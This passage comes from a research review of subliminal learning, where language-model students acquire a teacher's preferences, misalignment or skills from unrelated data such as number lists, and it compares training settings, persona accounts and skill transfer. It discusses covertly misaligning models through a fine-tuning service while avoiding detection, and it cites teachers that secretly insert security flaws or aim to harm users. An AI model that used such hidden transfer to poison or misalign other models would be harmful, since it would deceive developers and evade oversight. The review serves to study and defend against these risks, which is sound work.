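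*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* repeats the comparison with a preference for cats. At the shared learning rate, transfer again formed an upside-down U as the rank rose. When the researchers tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

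The shared learning rate may also explain why the animals in the table peak at different ranks. Some animals need a higher rate than others, and if the rate is fixed, a higher rank could partly make up for a rate that is too low. Nief and colleagues suggest instead that the best rank depends on how confident the teacher and student are at the tokens where they disagree. In their experiments, the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most probable token, while the preference for eagles transferred better with more random sampling. These results fit their suggestion but don't test it directly.

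The 87% figure comes from runs in which the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer at each rank, excluding only rates that made the student incoherent. A developer would more likely choose the rate that best predicts held-out data. When the researchers used that method, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. An ordinary training run may therefore produce a much weaker effect than the runs tuned for transfer.

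Tuning the learning rate explains only the left half of the U. The right half, where transfer weakens at high ranks and vanishes with full fine-tuning, remained until the researchers added data. With 500,000 lists, the preference for cats transferred strongly at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on a million lists, a student of an owl-loving teacher named the owl 86% of the time. An earlier blog post by one of the same researchers, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, had reported that full fine-tuning works with the right learning rate and enough data.

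Other results count against the claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Amjith and colleagues trained students based on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, on 100,000 lists for each of six traits. On average, the log-probability of an answer with the trait rose by 3.87 at LoRA rank 8 and by 3.42 at rank 256, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 48 and 31. This measure can detect shifts too small to change a student's answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages above. But the students they fully fine-tuned, without LoRA, on the cat lists also generated cats more often than the original model did.

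Full fine-tuning can pass on the trait even with 10,000 lists if the teacher gets the trait from a steering vector instead of a system prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt first found this, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* replicates it for owls, cats and dogs. With these teachers, LoRA students picked up the trait about equally well at every rank from 1 to 256. A stronger signal in the data apparently makes the student's training settings matter less.

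Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require LoRA and isn't an artifact of it. But Nief and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned student of an ordinary prompted teacher seems to need tens of times more data than one trained with LoRA.

### Why would limiting the student help?

LoRA makes subliminal learning stronger. This is surprising because LoRA is a form of regularization, meaning it restricts how freely a model can fit its training data, and developers often use regularization to prevent unintended changes in a model's behaviour.

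*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* proposes that a preference for cats is a simple way to fit the teacher's numbers. A student could memorise the lists, which takes many separate adjustments, or it could learn one general change that makes every list slightly more likely and includes a preference for cats. A rank-1 student has little room to memorise, so the general change is its best option. A fully fine-tuned student has room for both and can predict its training lists well without acquiring much of the preference.

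If this is right, other restrictions should have the same effect as a low rank. The researchers tested two penalties that pull the entries of A and B towards zero after every training step. For an entry θ, learning rate η and penalty strength λ, the updates are

L2: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ,

L1: θ ← sign(θ) · max(|θ| − ηλ, 0).

The L2 penalty shrinks every entry by the same proportion. The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every entry's size, which sets the small ones to exactly zero.

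With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student without a penalty almost never named the cat. It did so 80% of the time with the L1 penalty and 78% with the L2 penalty, compared with 62% for a rank-8 student without a penalty. Penalties also worked at rank 256. This is good evidence that low rank matters because it restricts the student, not because of a quirk in how LoRA works.

However, the researchers tested L2 penalties with strengths from 10 to 1,000, far above the 0.1 or less that developers commonly use for this kind of penalty, known as weight decay. The experiment supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that ordinary weight decay has a noticeable effect.

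The researchers also looked for the preference in the students' weights. They split the change in each weight matrix into independent directions and ranked these by size. In the rank-256 student with the L2 penalty, most of the change lay along one direction in each matrix, and keeping only that direction preserved the whole preference. In the fully fine-tuned owl student, the change was spread over many directions, but the largest eight in each matrix reproduced the full 86% preference once the researchers scaled them up to the size of the original change. A few directions in each matrix seem to be enough for the preference, even when training changes much else in the student.

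More complicated traits should then need a higher rank, and some evidence suggests that they do. The researchers trained a teacher to answer in French when a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students learned this behaviour best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and even less well at rank 32 and above. Reproducing the behaviour in full took about three directions of the teacher's weight change. But the researchers tested only one such teacher, with a LoRA rank of 8, so the best rank for students might depend on the teacher's rank rather than the complexity of the trait.

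Too much restriction can also reduce transfer. In logit-linear selection, where researchers pick examples from an existing dataset, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model increased transfer up to a point, but a further fourfold increase in the penalty erased some or all of the gain. Under this account, each trait should have a best level of restriction. Researchers can't yet predict that level because they have no independent measure of how simple a trait is for a given model.

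### Why repeating the data is not enough

Training repeatedly on the same lists can pass on a trait less effectively than training on a larger set of lists. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports an experiment in which cat students made 40 passes through 10,000 lists. Within a few passes, they could reproduce those lists and had stopped improving on new ones, though their preference for cats kept growing slowly. After 40 passes, or 400,000 examples in total, the higher-rank students still showed a weaker preference than students that had made two passes through 25,800 different lists, or 51,600 examples.

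The researchers again explain this in terms of memorisation. Repeating a list the student has already memorised gives it nothing more to memorise, while each new list adds to the total. With enough different lists, learning what they have in common becomes simpler than memorising them all.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* gives a more precise account in terms of sampling error, which further training magnifies. To study this error, the researchers gave the teacher a known steering vector, froze the student's weights and trained only one vector in the student, so that they could measure how closely the two vectors matched.

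They split the teacher's vector into independent directions. For one direction, let δ be the size of the teacher's vector along it, and let λ measure how strongly a move along it changes the model's predictions of numbers. After k steps at learning rate η, a student without sampling error would recover the fraction

φ = 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of δ. If the student trains on N tokens that the teacher sampled, its expected squared error in this direction is about

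(1 − φ)²δ² + φ²/(Nλ).

The part with δ is what the student hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks as training continues. The part with N is the sampling error, which grows with training until it reaches 1/(Nλ).

Suppose ηλ is 0.1 for a direction that affects the numbers strongly and 0.001 for one that affects them weakly. After 50 steps, the student has recovered over 99% of the strong direction but only 5% of the weak one. Recovering 95% of the weak direction takes about 3,000 steps, and by then the squared sampling error is about 90 times as large in the weak direction as in the strong one.

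Repeating the data increases k but not N, so further training eventually adds more error than it removes. New lists increase N, which lets the student train for longer before its error starts to rise. In the experiments, a student with 500 lists was closest to the teacher's vector after 100 steps, and its error then rose. With 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 lists, the best stopping points were 190, 330, 560 and 880 steps. Fresh replies to the same 500 requests worked as well as replies to new requests.

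This account only partly fits the 40-pass experiment. It correctly predicts that new lists help more than repeated ones, but the students' preference for cats never fell, although the rise in error might suggest that it would. This is possibly because naming cats depends mainly on a few directions, while the researchers' measure of error gives weight to all of them. The researchers trained only one vector, so they don't know whether the same mathematics applies to LoRA or full fine-tuning.

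Another result gives reason to doubt that sampling error is the whole explanation. The students that learned to answer in French trained on the teacher's full probabilities for about 90,000 lists, which removes the error from sampling digits. Fully fine-tuned students still failed to learn the behaviour at any learning rate, although they matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. Apparently, a student that can change every weight has other ways to match those probabilities, which fits the simplicity account. This evidence isn't decisive, because there was only one fully fine-tuned run per setting and the trait is more complicated than a favourite animal.

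### Does the effect need Adam?

Researchers also disagree about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for every weight, while an adaptive optimiser such as Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

Blank and colleagues found that SGD did not pass on a preference for cats, even when they adjusted its learning rate to reach about the same final loss as Adam. They attribute this to a small share of the LoRA weights having unusually large gradients. If one weight has a gradient of 10 and another 0.01, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far. A learning rate low enough to keep the first stable leaves the second almost unchanged, so the weak push towards the teacher's trait is lost. Adam moves the two by similar amounts.

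To test this explanation, they froze the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest gradients and trained the rest using SGD with the same learning rate for every weight, and the preference transferred. So the student can pick up the preference without Adam, as long as something else stops a few weights from dominating the updates.

Nief and colleagues, however, got about as much transfer from SGD as from Adam, though Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with the same settings. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* resolves part of the disagreement. Its rank-8 students acquired the preference with SGD at a learning rate of 3, 15,000 times the rate used with Adam. After 4,500 steps, SGD had worked with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Adam worked with the repeated lists too.

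This explains why Blank and colleagues saw no transfer when they used SGD on 10,000 lists, but not how Nief and colleagues got transfer with SGD from the same number of lists. Adaptive optimisers make the effect easier to produce, though they aren't necessary.

### Models and animals that seemed immune

Some models appear to resist subliminal learning no matter how carefully researchers train them. Hu and colleagues trained rank-8 students based on four models and tuned the learning rate for each. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B still barely changed, so a poor learning rate can't be the only reason for such failures.

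When Hu and colleagues searched for the teacher's prompt, they reliably found the right animal for the Llama models too, which showed that the number lists contained the trait. They concluded that the students were failing to learn it, and that training should work better if it more closely resembled learning a new system prompt.

Two changes to the student's setup each produced transfer in the Llama models. The first was to add 16 meaningless tokens, either random ones or emojis, to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. These tokens were meant to give the student more places to store the effect of the teacher's prompt. The second was to train only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into the list of numbers that enters the model's first layer.

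As a control, Hu and colleagues trained only the output matrix, which has the same number of entries as the embedding matrix, and saw no comparable effect. Transfer therefore depends on which weights a student can change, as well as how many. This complicates the idea that restriction alone makes transfer stronger. It fits better with evidence from Nief and colleagues that students store much of the preference in how their early layers respond to tokens that appear in both training and testing, such as those of the system prompt.

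Some animal preferences that seemed impossible to transfer may transfer under the right training settings. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for kangaroos didn't transfer in Qwen, and Blank and colleagues found no transfer for rabbits or frogs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports strong transfer for all three at rank 1, but only within a narrow range of learning rates. A preference for leopards still didn't transfer reliably.

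The new results for rabbits and frogs are a problem for the steering account, which had seemed to explain why the effect failed for those animals. But the results come from one run per animal. The researchers also counted mentions of the animal in answers to everyday requests, such as describing a perfect weekend, whereas Blank and colleagues had asked for a favourite animal. The students may have come to mention frogs more often without preferring them.

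Researchers can also miss a real effect if they only ask students to name their favourite animal in one word. Many Qwen students answer "Qwen" to this question but mention the teacher's animal when responding to everyday requests.

### Ordinary training

Several common training choices strengthen subliminal learning. Commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA, Adam is a standard optimiser, and most developers would prefer more unique examples to fewer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* recommends that auditors of synthetic data consider how developers will train on it, because the same dataset can have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another.

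Real datasets, unlike the experimental ones, usually combine data from many sources, which should weaken the effect. When Hu and colleagues replaced some of 10,000 number lists with numbers from an unbiased source, the student's preference generally weakened as the replaced share grew. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports a similar test with prose, which mixed answers from a teacher biased in favour of Ronald Reagan with answers from an unbiased model. When the biased share was small, students named Reagan as their favourite president no more often than the untrained model did.

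Prose may still be a greater concern than number lists. With number lists, some preferences hardly transferred when the researchers chose the learning rate by its loss on held-out data, as a developer normally would. Choosing it this way made little difference when the training data were filtered answers to ordinary questions. Models trained at every LoRA rank still acquired the teacher's preference for Catholicism, Reagan or the United Kingdom, though fully fine-tuned models acquired less of it. Part of this transfer probably depends on faint traces of meaning in the answers, but a developer who had filtered the data would still face the same problem.

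*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the effect as very brittle and notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on. Brittleness makes accidental transfer less likely, but it offers less protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker could keep trying until a dataset worked. The post warns that someone with access to a company's fine-tuning service could use subliminal learning to misalign a model while avoiding detection.

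The experiments on rank, penalties, data and optimisers all used open-weight models, and the largest in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* has 12 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in GPT-4.1, but its training settings are unknown, so we can't tell from those results how these factors work in larger models. A larger model has more capacity to fit its data without acquiring a trait, which might weaken the effect under full fine-tuning. But frontier developers also have far more unique data than the million lists in the largest of these experiments, and more data strengthens the effect. Nobody has published a test of whether model size or the amount of data matters more at that scale.

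Researchers also don't know whether the same patterns hold when a model learns from feedback on its own replies instead of copying a teacher's. Nearly all of the evidence comes from datasets that researchers built to produce the effect, although Hu and colleagues cite early signs of something similar in data not designed for this purpose.

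## What does the student acquire: a preference, a word habit or a character?

When a student names the owl as its favourite animal, the smallest change that could explain the answer is a word habit, in which the word "owl" has become more likely. Morgulis and Hewitt define the effect in roughly this way, as a rise in the probability of a chosen string of text in reply to a set of questions. If the student has acquired only a word habit, "owl" should be more likely wherever the word fits, including in answers about its least favourite animal.

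A preference would be more selective. A student that prefers owls should name them as its favourite animal but not as its least favourite, and should also favour them in tasks where it isn't describing itself.

The training could also change the character the student plays. Developers train a chat model to write the replies of a character, the helpful assistant, and the student may have learned that this assistant loves owls. If so, the trait should appear when the student writes as the assistant and weaken when it writes as someone else.

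The standard owl prompt makes these possibilities hard to separate because it repeats the word "owls", states a preference and addresses the assistant as "you". A student that copied the prompt's whole effect would show signs of all three.

### The animal the student likes least

Blank and colleagues report, without giving figures, that students of a cat-loving teacher never name the cat as their least favourite animal. This counts against a mere habit of saying "cat". In Amjith and colleagues' experiment, such students named a cat in 42% of answers when asked what animal they love, compared with 8% for the original model, and in 0% when asked what animal they hate.

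This is weaker evidence than it looks. A word habit that adds a fixed amount to the logit of "cat" multiplies the odds of that answer by the same factor for every question, and the rise from 8% to 42% implies a factor of about eight. The original model also named a cat as an animal it hates in 0% of answers. If its true rate was one in 10,000, the habit would raise that to about eight in 10,000, and a few hundred answers would usually still contain no cats. The question would be more informative for an animal that the original model often says it hates.

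Teachers that hate an animal provide a better test, because the topic stays the same while the attitude reverses. Amjith and colleagues replaced "love" with "hate" in the teacher's prompt and asked the students what they liked:

| Trait | Students of a teacher that loves it | Students of a teacher that hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
| Cat | 42% | 39% |

The results for crimson and owls are consistent with the student acquiring a preference, although students whose teachers hated crimson or owls still gave the hated word a higher log-probability than the original model did. The result for cats is consistent with the student acquiring the topic without an attitude toward it. When asked what they hate, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, while the third named one 60% of the time.

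The teacher's attitude seems to reach the student's weights even when the student's answers don't show it. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weight changes with the directions that represent 12,688 English words in the original model. The best match was "disgusting" for all 19 students of hating teachers, including the cat students, and for none of the students of loving or neutral teachers. A student can therefore say it loves cats while its weights contain a change associated with disgust. Perhaps a question about love prompts a positive answer regardless of training, and cats are the animal the student names most easily.

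### Puns and unprompted mentions

Some students do more than name the animal. Nief and colleagues give "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a cat student's reply. The pun comes before the word "cats", so the student must have learned more than a higher probability for that one word. The pun could still come from a general shift towards the subject of cats, since jokes about purring are common in text about them. The pirate student described earlier and the students that acquired misalignment are better evidence for a change of character, because no single word or subject connects their answers.

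Students also mention the animal when nobody has asked about animals. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the cat, owl and dog students trained on enough number lists mentioned their animal more often in short stories and in answers to ten everyday questions, on topics such as budgeting and forming habits. The change therefore affects more than what the student says about itself.

But a word habit would also produce extra mentions, so it would help to know where they occur. A student that prefers cats should mention them more readily when describing a perfect weekend than when explaining how a computer works. The researchers used both requests in some of their tests but combined the results. Mentioning cats while explaining a computer could also mean that the student picked up the teacher's instruction to fill its answers with love for the animal.

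### When a related trait gains more

If training only made the teacher's favourite word more likely, related words should gain little. Zhao and Zhong tested this by measuring how a teacher with one trait changes the student's probability of giving many different answers. They record the results in a trait-transfer matrix:

SL(z, z′) = average over q of log [p_z(z′ | q) / p₀(z′ | q)].

Here z is the teacher's trait, z′ is a possible answer, and q is a question such as "What's your favorite color?" The student's probabilities are p₀ before training and p_z after it. An entry of 1 means the answer became about 2.7 times as likely. The entries with z = z′ measure ordinary subliminal learning, and the others measure cross-trait transfer.

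In one experiment, training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for emerald raised the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Zhao and Zhong found many such cases in 900 evaluations, which covered 30 teachers for each of 30 combinations of model, type of trait and type of training data. In 678 evaluations (75.3%), another trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 (56.4%), a trait from the same group did, such as a colour of similar hue or a city in the same region.

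At least one competitor gained more than the teacher's trait in 75.3% of the evaluations, but the teacher's trait had 29 competitors. If the gains were random, it would gain the most only once in 30 times, and it did so in about a quarter of the evaluations. The teacher's trait clearly has an advantage, but often not a large enough one to beat every competitor. The margin was sometimes small, and a competitor led by more than 1 on the matrix's scale in only 46.4% of the evaluations. The 900 results aren't independent, because the same traits and models recur throughout.

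A large gain in probability doesn't necessarily make an answer common. After a student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved vermilion, its probability of answering "red" had grown the most, but its most likely answer was "scarlet". Among the 30 colours tested, scarlet received 83% of the probability, red 17% and vermilion 0.0014%. Zhao and Zhong also ranked answers by final probability instead of gain in three of the 30 combinations, and a competitor still beat the teacher's trait in 71 of 90 cases.

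The vermilion student also shows how this happens during training. For the first 50 steps, "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "vermilion" gained similar amounts relative to a control student. Red and scarlet then pulled ahead, while vermilion lost nearly all of its gain. The student seems to have moved towards a family of colours first, and its existing associations may then have determined which name it used. Amjith and colleagues found something similar in another model. The teacher's trait gained the most among 30 possible answers in only five of 30 students. "Hawk" could gain more than "eagle", and "scarlet" more than "crimson".

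A habit involving one word does not easily explain these results. A preference explains them better, since someone who loves vermilion would probably like scarlet too, but a shift towards a topic would explain them equally well.

Experiments on teachers with two favourites give a reason to doubt that students acquire preferences in the ordinary sense. A person can easily love both red and azure. Zhao and Zhong told teachers to love two colours, using some pairs that changed the model's activations in similar directions and others that changed them in opposed directions. With opposed pairs, one colour ended above the control student's level and the other below it in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for similar pairs. In another example, an instruction to keep lions in mind made "lion" much more likely, but adding sharks to the instruction pushed it slightly below the control. The student behaves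 more as if the teacher's traits had been added together and partly cancelled out than as if it had a list of favourites, which is what one would expect if each trait acts as a steering vector.

The clusters of related traits are also hard to reconcile with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. If the connections are arbitrary, as that paper proposes, a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions needn't write similar numbers. But Zhao and Zhong found that one trait tended to transfer more to another when the two shifted the teacher's output in more similar ways. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across 12 experiments with Qwen2.5-7B.

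Both could be partly right. If prompts about tigers and lions change the model's activations in similar ways, they could also shift the numbers in similar ways, even if the connections between activations and numbers are arbitrary. This requires that small changes in activations have small effects on the output. The numbers would then mean nothing to a reader but still reflect which traits are alike.

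### Drawing the teacher's animal

The tests so far all rely on words that the student produces. Amjith and colleagues removed this limitation by using students as part of an image generator. Their base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is the text encoder for Qwen-Image, a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an image. The text encoder reads the prompt but doesn't write anything, and the generator uses only the encoder's activations at the words of the prompt.

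The researchers trained the students on number lists as usual, swapped them in as the text encoder, and left the rest of the generator unchanged. They wrote prompts that call for an animal without naming one, and another model judged whether each picture showed the student's animal. Compared with the original encoder, its share changed as follows:

| Student | Prompt | Change in points (95% interval) |
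|---|---|---|
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 (2.6 to 16.7) |
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 (3.7 to 14.6) |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 (2.1 to 15.2) |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 (0.5 to 8.3) |

The intervals are wide, but a second run supports the result. In each of five training seeds, cat and owl students produced more pictures of their animal than students of a neutral teacher did, by 8.3 points on average. The effect was also specific to the student's animal. Given the prompt "My favorite animal.", cat students increased the share of cats but not lions, and lion students did the reverse.

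This suggests that the change goes beyond how the student describes itself, because a prompt like "A predator." doesn't ask about the assistant or its likes, and the student never answers it. The result also rules out a word habit confined to the output layer, because the generator doesn't use the student's word probabilities. Training on numbers must therefore have changed how the student represents the prompt.

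Subliminal learning also changed how the students represent pictures. Amjith and colleagues showed students unrelated images, such as clouds and landscapes, and measured how far their activations had moved towards those for images of the trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.4% of the distance between the activations for images of other animals or colours and those for images of the trait. Students of a neutral teacher showed essentially no shift. When a photograph of a cat gradually faded into one of an owl, or a grey picture gained colour, 26 of 30 students recognised their own trait earlier than students with other traits did.

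In images, however, the student seems to have acquired the topic of cats without the teacher's attitude. Students of a cat-loving teacher increased the share of cats by 16.5 points on prompts about a loved animal and by 25.2 points on prompts such as "The animal I hate the most." A preference for cats should have made them less common in pictures of hated animals. Students of a cat-hating teacher showed the same pattern more weakly, with increases of 7.8 and 15.1 points.

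Preferences for colours and art styles barely showed in the pictures, even though the students with those preferences had representations of images that shifted at least as much as those of the students with animal preferences. Amjith and colleagues traced the difference to how the image generator uses the prompt. The colour of a dress depends mostly on the activations at the word "dress", while the choice of animal depends on the whole prompt. Much of the student's change is a constant vector added at every word, which is enough to influence the animal but too weak at any single word to change a colour. The colours therefore failed to appear more because of how the generator works than because of what the student learned.

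### Has the assistant become a different character?

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect the student's character to change. According to this theory, as described in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026), a language model learns to predict many characters from its original training text. Developers then train it to behave as one of them, the assistant. Further examples of the assistant's behaviour give the model evidence about which character the assistant is.

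*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) explains how this theory would account for emergent misalignment. An assistant that secretly inserts security flaws into code is probably malicious, so training on such code also strengthens malicious behaviour elsewhere. The paper also notes that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. In subliminal learning, the evidence would have to be much subtler, with certain numbers being slightly more typical of an assistant that loves owls.

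Amram tested whether a model already makes this connection before developers train it as an assistant. The number lists came from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with a prompt to love either owls or trains. Amram then gave each list x to the version of the model that had only had its original training on text, with a short description of the assistant before it, and calculated

Λ(x) = log P(x | the assistant loves owls) − log P(x | the assistant loves trains).

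A positive score means that the owl description makes the numbers easier to predict. When single lists were compared, the owl teacher's list scored higher than the train teacher's only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 96% when Amram added up the scores of 30 lists from each teacher. It was 84% for owls against eagles. When asked directly which teacher had written the lists, the assistant version of Olmo was right only 61% of the time on owls against trains.

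The connection between owls and certain numbers therefore exists before any training as an assistant, as the persona selection model predicts. However, Amram's character descriptions also mention owls and trains by name. A header that only gave owls as the page's topic might work just as well. If so, the language model would be matching numbers to a topic rather than to a character.

Amram's other test used prompts that differ more in character than in topic. One gave the teacher a secret desire to harm the user, the other gave it a secret desire to become the user's closest friend, and both told it to act helpfully. The method could tell the two teachers apart from their ordinary written answers, but not from their numbers, where it scored 52%. This is weak evidence that number lists convey topics better than intentions, because the instruction to act helpfully may have left almost no difference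 in the numbers, and students train on thousands of lists instead of 30.

### Does the trait belong to the assistant's name?

If the student had acquired a general preference, it should survive a change in how the developer introduces the assistant. Nief and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a default system prompt: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In the usual experiments, this prompt is present both when the student trains and when researchers test it. Nief and colleagues varied it, using an empty prompt or one that introduces the assistant as ChatGPT from OpenAI. At LoRA rank 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf as follows:

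| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The preference for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt. Even the remaining 12.9% may have little to do with the wolf-loving teacher. It is higher than the untrained model's 8.9%, but students trained with the ChatGPT prompt also scored close to 12.9% when tested without a prompt. Removing the default prompt may by itself make even an untrained model name wolves more often.

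This also limits what the unprompted mentions of animals can show. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* tested all its students with the default system prompt they were trained with. Their preference carried over to new questions, but the tests don't show whether it would carry over to a different system prompt.

Nief and colleagues then tested which part of the prompt mattered by switching LoRA's correction on or off at individual tokens while the student answered. Cat and eagle students kept most of their preference when the correction was active only at the token "Qwen", and lost nearly all of it when the correction was active everywhere except at "Qwen". Most of the effect came from the early layers, where language models tend to retrieve facts about people and things named in the text.

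The student may have learned a fact about itself, that Qwen loves wolves, and comparing different prompts gives this some support. Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with several introductions. Students generally named the wolf much more often when the introduction included an assistant's name. With "You are helpful.", which gives no name, they named the wolf at most 13.4% of the time at any rank. With a paragraph of gibberish about ceiling fans and umbrellas, the highest figure was 10.8%.

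But the model's own name didn't produce the highest rate. Students reached 50.4% when the prompt introduced them as Qwen, 75.8% as Claude and 97.9% as ChatGPT. If the preference were attached to an existing idea of being Qwen, one would expect "Qwen" to work best. A defender of the self-concept view could reply that a prompt such as "You are Claude" tells the model which character to play, and that the preference attaches to that character.

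The rival explanation is that the student attaches the preference to tokens that appear in every example. The requests and numbers vary but the system prompt stays the same, so a change in how the student processes one of its tokens can influence every reply. When the test prompt contains that token, the preference reappears. On this view, "Qwen" matters because it appears in every example, not because it refers to the student.

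The best evidence for this comes from students trained with an empty system prompt. Some still acquired a preference for owls or wolves, though the wolf effect was much weaker. Training and testing shared only the tokens of the chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The preference appeared when Nief and colleagues applied LoRA's correction only at these markers, and disappeared when they applied it everywhere else. The markers don't name anyone, but they aren't completely unrelated to the assistant's role, because they show which messages belong to it.

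Hu and colleagues found that meaningless tokens helped their Llama students acquire a preference. This result also supports the rival explanation, because random tokens are very unlikely to be part of a self-concept.

Repetition can't fully explain the effect either, since the gibberish paragraph was also repeated in every example and did almost nothing for Qwen. Removing the chat template also eliminated the effect, even though the same introduction still appeared before every example. A name may be an easy place to store the change because the early layers already respond strongly to names. This would explain why an assistant's name works better than gibberish without assuming that the student has any view of itself.

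Another experiment suggests that the name triggers the preference but isn't needed to express it. Nief and colleagues ran a trained student with the Qwen prompt and copied some of its early-layer activations into an untrained model whose prompt said it was ChatGPT. The untrained model then showed the preference. This worked when they inserted the activations at many different tokens, but failed at the last token before the reply, probably because later layers need to pass the information on from an earlier position.

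Other kinds of training can also produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained to write insecure code under a prompt that calls them malicious and evil. They rarely misbehaved when tested without a system prompt, but misbehaved again when told "You are evil." A prompt that only mentioned writing code also brought back the misbehaviour to some degree, even though it contained no name.

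*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented token that marked the setting in which a model had learned to misbehave. Prompts containing the token brought the behaviour back, often even when they negated the original statement. This suggests that the model responded more to the token than to the sentence's meaning. But English synonyms for the token often had the same effect, so the association wasn't tied to one exact string. Results varied widely between training runs.

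A fairly simple experiment could help show whether the wolf preference is tied to a self-concept or only to a repeated name. Researchers could train one student with "You are Claude" in every example and another with a sentence that mentions Claude without saying that the student is Claude. If both acquired the preference equally well, it would be tied only to the name. If only the first did, the preference would depend on telling the student that it is Claude.

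## Can knowledge and skills pass the same way as preferences?

A student that names the owl as its favourite animal has gained a preference but no new skill, since the base model could already write the word. Developers usually want distillation to give the student new skills or knowledge. The MNIST student, which learned to recognise digits after being trained on noise images, shows that a skill can pass between very small networks. Most experiments on language models, however, have tested only preferences and personas.

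A teacher could pass on four kinds of thing:

- A tendency is something the model does more often, although it was always able to do it, such as praising owls or giving harmful advice.
- A strengthened skill is one that the student already had in a weaker form.
- A new skill is one that the student lacked completely.
- A fact, in the sense used here, is an item that nobody can work out from other items, such as a telephone number.

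### A function that no model had seen

*Beyond Owls* tests a new skill with a task that no language model could have seen in training, so a model has to learn it from examples. The task is to predict the output of a small neural network with 420 fixed, random weights. The network turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. For example, it turns −4, −16, −3 and 25 into 5, 6, −3 and 3.

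The teacher, based on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on 50,000 examples. The researchers scored its answers on 3,000 new inputs with

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the correct output, ŷ is the model's answer and ȳ is the average correct output. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. The teacher scored 0.92.

The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every example that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. The student started from the same model as the teacher and trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers also removed digits, number words such as "seven" and sign words such as "minus" from these probabilities.

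The student scored 0.38. A linear formula fitted to the correct answers scored 0.27, so this student seems to have learned part of the function that a linear formula misses. But this was the best of three attempts. With two other random networks, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits of 0.27 and 0.26. All three students did much better than always answering with the average, which is good evidence that part of a new skill can pass, but the evidence that the nonlinear part passes is weaker.

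A student trained on the same text, but only on the tokens that the teacher sampled, scored 0.00. It still answered every question with four numbers separated by commas, which the original model did in only three of 3,000 answers. In this experiment, training on sampled text passed on the answer format but not the skill. The format is closer to a tendency than to a new skill, because the original model can write four numbers if a prompt tells it to.

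### Counting letters

Language models can count letters, but not reliably. In *Beyond Owls*, the original Qwen model was right 27.3% of the time when asked how often a letter appears in a string of 11 to 13 mostly obscure words. Each count from 0 to 10 was equally common in the test, so random guessing would score about 9%.

A teacher fine-tuned on counting scored 97.6%. It then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers discarded any example with words related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the sampled text of the remaining answers scored 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

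The effect was larger when the researchers restricted LoRA in both the teacher and the student to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This teacher was slightly worse at counting, at 95.2%, but its student reached 59.8%. Developers don't normally restrict LoRA this way, so the first result may be a better guide to ordinary training.

The skill didn't pass to Nemotron-3-Nano, a model from a different family. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on counting raised Nemotron to 80.9%. This is consistent with a shared base model being important. But Nemotron also started at about the level of guessing, so it had hardly any skill to strengthen. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

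### Could a prompt or a steering vector do the same?

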